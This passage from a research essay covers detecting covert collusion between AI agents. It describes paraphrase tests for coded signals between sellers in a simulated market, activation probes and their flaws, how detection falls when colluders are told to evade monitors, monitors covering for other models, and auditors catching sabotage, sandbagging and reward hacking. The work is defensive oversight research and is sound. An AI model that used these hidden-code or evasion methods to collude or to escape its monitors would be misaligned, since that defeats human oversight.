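where ε is the relative entropy, a measure of how far coded messages differ statistically from innocent ones. If ε is 0.02, no such monitor can exceed 0.6. If ε is zero, it can only guess.

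The intended listener must still act on the code, which leaves evidence in its behaviour. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this evidence by rewording messages without changing their meaning. The rewording should change the behaviour of a partner that relies on a code in the wording, but not the behaviour of an outsider that doesn't know the code.

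The experiment used a simulated market in which three sellers and three buyers, all running on a DeepSeek model, traded for ten hours. Two of the sellers were the suspects. One, the speaker, sent short remarks about the market from a script. The other, the partner, read each remark before setting its next price. The test took place afterwards, on the logged prompts:

1. Take the prompt that the partner received and replace the speaker's remark with a paraphrase.
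2. Collect five replies to the original prompt and five to the altered one. Sort them by whether the partner lowered, held or raised its price, or withdrew its offer.
3. Measure how far the two sets of replies differ, using the total variation distance (0 to 1).
4. Subtract the difference between two sets of replies to the original prompt, since replies vary by chance.
5. Repeat all of this with the outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, notes or memory.

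If the partner held its price in all five original replies but in only one of the five altered ones, the difference would be 0.8. Subtracting a chance difference of 0.2 would give 0.6 as its response to the wording. The final score is the partner's response minus the outsider's. The table gives this score for each kind of market and shows how many of the ten markets a separate monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged for collusion when it read every seller's messages.

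| What the two suspects had | Partner's response minus outsider's | Markets flagged by the message monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| A shared reward | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| A shared reward, with the speaker's plans stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| A shared reward and a code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| The same, with stated plans that matched the code | 0.48 | 9 of 10 |
| The same, with stated plans that contradicted it | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

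The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets. The score was high whenever there was a code and close to zero when there wasn't. The message monitor flagged fewer markets with only a code than markets with no arrangement. When it read only the speaker's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets. Many of its false alarms came from sellers who openly discussed price floors without being told to, so some of those alarms may have been at least partly correct.

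These results show that the test can find a code that two models have been given, but not that models invent such codes, since Denamganaï supplied both the code and the speaker's script. The test also can't detect a code carried by a message's content rather than its wording. The colluders didn't know they would be tested. The test found no signal from two sellers who colluded only because they shared a reward.

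An overseer could adapt the test by treating the agent's transcript as the message and the monitor's verdict as the response. The overseer would reword the agent's explanations and check whether the verdict changed for the monitor but not for a fresh copy without its memory. This requires only logged prompts and the ability to run them again. But if the monitor and the copy had both learned the same convention in training, both would respond to it, and the difference between them would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding a model from another developer to the comparison, which would show whether the convention was in the weights.

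### Reading a model's internal activity

A detector can also use the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally as they read and write. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes a project that trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the scores of every agent in a group. One way to combine the scores is to look for a few agents whose scores differ from the rest.

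NARCBench is a set of test scenarios that includes committee votes, sabotaged code reviews and a game of blackjack. In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and tells a teammate when to bet more through ordinary table talk, using a code the two invent before each game. For each of four families of open models, the best probing method detected this with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even though the probes were trained on a very different kind of scenario. The probes were less reliable on other new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did far worse as a judge. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every run as collusion.

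Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that near-perfect scores like these mostly show that a probe can tell which agents received an instruction to collude. In the earlier tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had received one. Mohsin and Rahman built a new benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In a typical committee, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. Some members receive a private instruction to push for the option that the evidence doesn't support. Others receive the same instruction plus a note that they have declined it, and they refuse to take part.

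The earlier evaluations were flawed partly because they scored some discussions after the vote. A successful plot always ends with votes for the plotters' option, so a rule that only looked for such votes reached an AUROC of 0.990, even though it could not detect a plot before the vote. When two AI judges that read the public discussion had to decide before the vote, their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

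The most damaging flaw was the instruction itself. A probe trained by the Oxford method could not tell colluders from refusers. The researchers also rebuilt a second detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. Adding refusers to the training data seemed to solve the problem, until Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed:

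| Telling colluders from refusers (AUROC) | With the instruction | Instruction deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained by the Oxford method | 0.46 | not reported |
| Probe also trained on refusers | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The second probe also flagged 59 per cent of colluders who had neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. Deleting text gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop. But the third probe kept more of its accuracy after the same deletion, so unfamiliar input can't explain the whole drop.

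A third flaw was that the probe could draw on an instruction that text monitors never received, which made probes look better by comparison. In 57 per cent of attempts at collusion, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. The strongest monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5 per cent of attempts, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest discussions. The probe trained on refusers caught 86 per cent. Text monitors did badly mainly because the public discussion contained so little evidence.

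Activations contain some trace of a decision to collude. The third probe in the table learned from agents that had all received the same prompt, which let them choose whether to collude. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because the prompt was identical, the probe could not have relied on it to tell the two groups apart. Even the probe's best version caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and training it on more examples of agents that joined did not improve it.

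The researchers also trained a collusive goal into the weights of some agents, so that no prompt mentioned it. These agents are closer to the monitor that covers for another model because the two share a disposition. The probe trained on refusers ranked the colluding agents above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but its original alarm threshold no longer worked well. It flagged every group that contained colluding agents, and also 21 to 28 per cent of the groups that didn't. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent. Either probe may have detected some effect of the training other than collusion, since the colluding and honest agents had learned from different texts.

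Both probes remain largely untested on collusion that nobody asked for. When Mohsin and Rahman ran their main probe on transcripts of such collusion from another team's study, it did no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89, because those agents had discussed their collusion openly. Reading messages can't rule out a hidden code, but it takes little effort and can catch agents that collude openly.

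When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity, the share of attempts the probe caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent. When they also told colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, because the probe's scores for every agent had shifted downwards.

An overseer that wants to probe its monitors for collusion should compare monitors that report a violation they have recognised with monitors that recognise the same violation and cover for it. A probe trained to separate monitors that saw a violation from monitors that saw clean work would mostly detect the violation rather than the collusion. The overseer should take the probe's score before the monitor writes its verdict.

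### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs of models are colluding. A screen that catches 90 per cent of them finds 9. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 honest pairs, it adds about 100 false alarms, so the share of flagged pairs that are really colluding is

9/(9 + 100) ≈ 8 per cent.

Reducing false alarms would improve this figure far more than catching the tenth pair, which would barely change it. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the probe trained on refusers caught 70 per cent of attempts. If it performed equally well here, it would find 7 of the 10 colluding pairs and flag about 10 honest ones, so about 41 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The free-choice probe, which depends less on detecting an instruction, caught 24 per cent of attempts at that rate, so about 19 per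 cent of its alarms would be correct.

AI auditors that read transcripts do not come close to false-alarm rates that low. Hall and Thompson tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on transcripts in which people had labelled misbehaviour. With false alarms allowed in 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, and about 80 per cent of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. Covering is probably more like sandbagging, because the model conceals something it could have revealed. At those rates, an auditor would flag 8 of the 10 colluding pairs and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right.

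Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where an overseer has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An overseer that knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them:

share misbehaving = (share flagged − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate).

Estimating the share of colluding pairs by correcting for false alarms works much better for common misbehaviour than for rare collusion. Suppose the overseer believes that the false alarm rate is 4.9 per cent when it is really 5. If 10 per cent of pairs are colluding, the overseer estimates 10.1 per cent, but if 0.1 per cent are colluding, it estimates 0.23 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

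Subtle sabotage can be even harder to recognise. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each record of a research project. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54 per cent for sabotaged projects and 40 per cent for honest ones. A threshold low enough to catch 82 per cent of sabotaged projects also flagged 73 per cent of honest ones. If one project in 100 were sabotaged, only about 1.6 per cent of the projects flagged at a threshold of 50 per cent would be sabotaged.

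A second screen can remove most false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the first screen's errors. Suppose the overseer applies a second, equally accurate screen to the 109 flagged pairs. About 8 colluding pairs and one honest pair would remain, so the second alarm would be right about 89 per cent of the time. But if half of the honest pairs among the 109 had been flagged because of an oddity in their work that also triggers the second screen, about 50 honest pairs would remain, and the second alarm would be right only about 14 per cent of the time.

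An AI auditor that can see an earlier alarm may simply repeat it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined an auditor that reviewed chains of work by Claude models. The auditor blamed someone in 62.6 per cent of cases where an agent in the chain had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4 per cent of cases with a real defect. An overseer should therefore hide the first result from the second auditor and mix flagged cases with unflagged ones.

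Two-stage searches can work on a large scale when they look for something concrete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe. Collusion has no marker as clear as a web address. The second stage also relied on one Claude model to report on others, which is a weakness when looking for collusion.

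How accurate a screen must be depends on what the overseer does with its alarms. The 109 flagged pairs are about 80 times as likely to be colluding as pairs chosen at random, so it makes sense to concentrate audits and planted tests on them. Giving their members new partners is also easy and does little harm to an honest pair. Retraining or withdrawing a monitor after one alarm is much harder to justify, because about eleven out of every twelve flagged pairs would be innocent.
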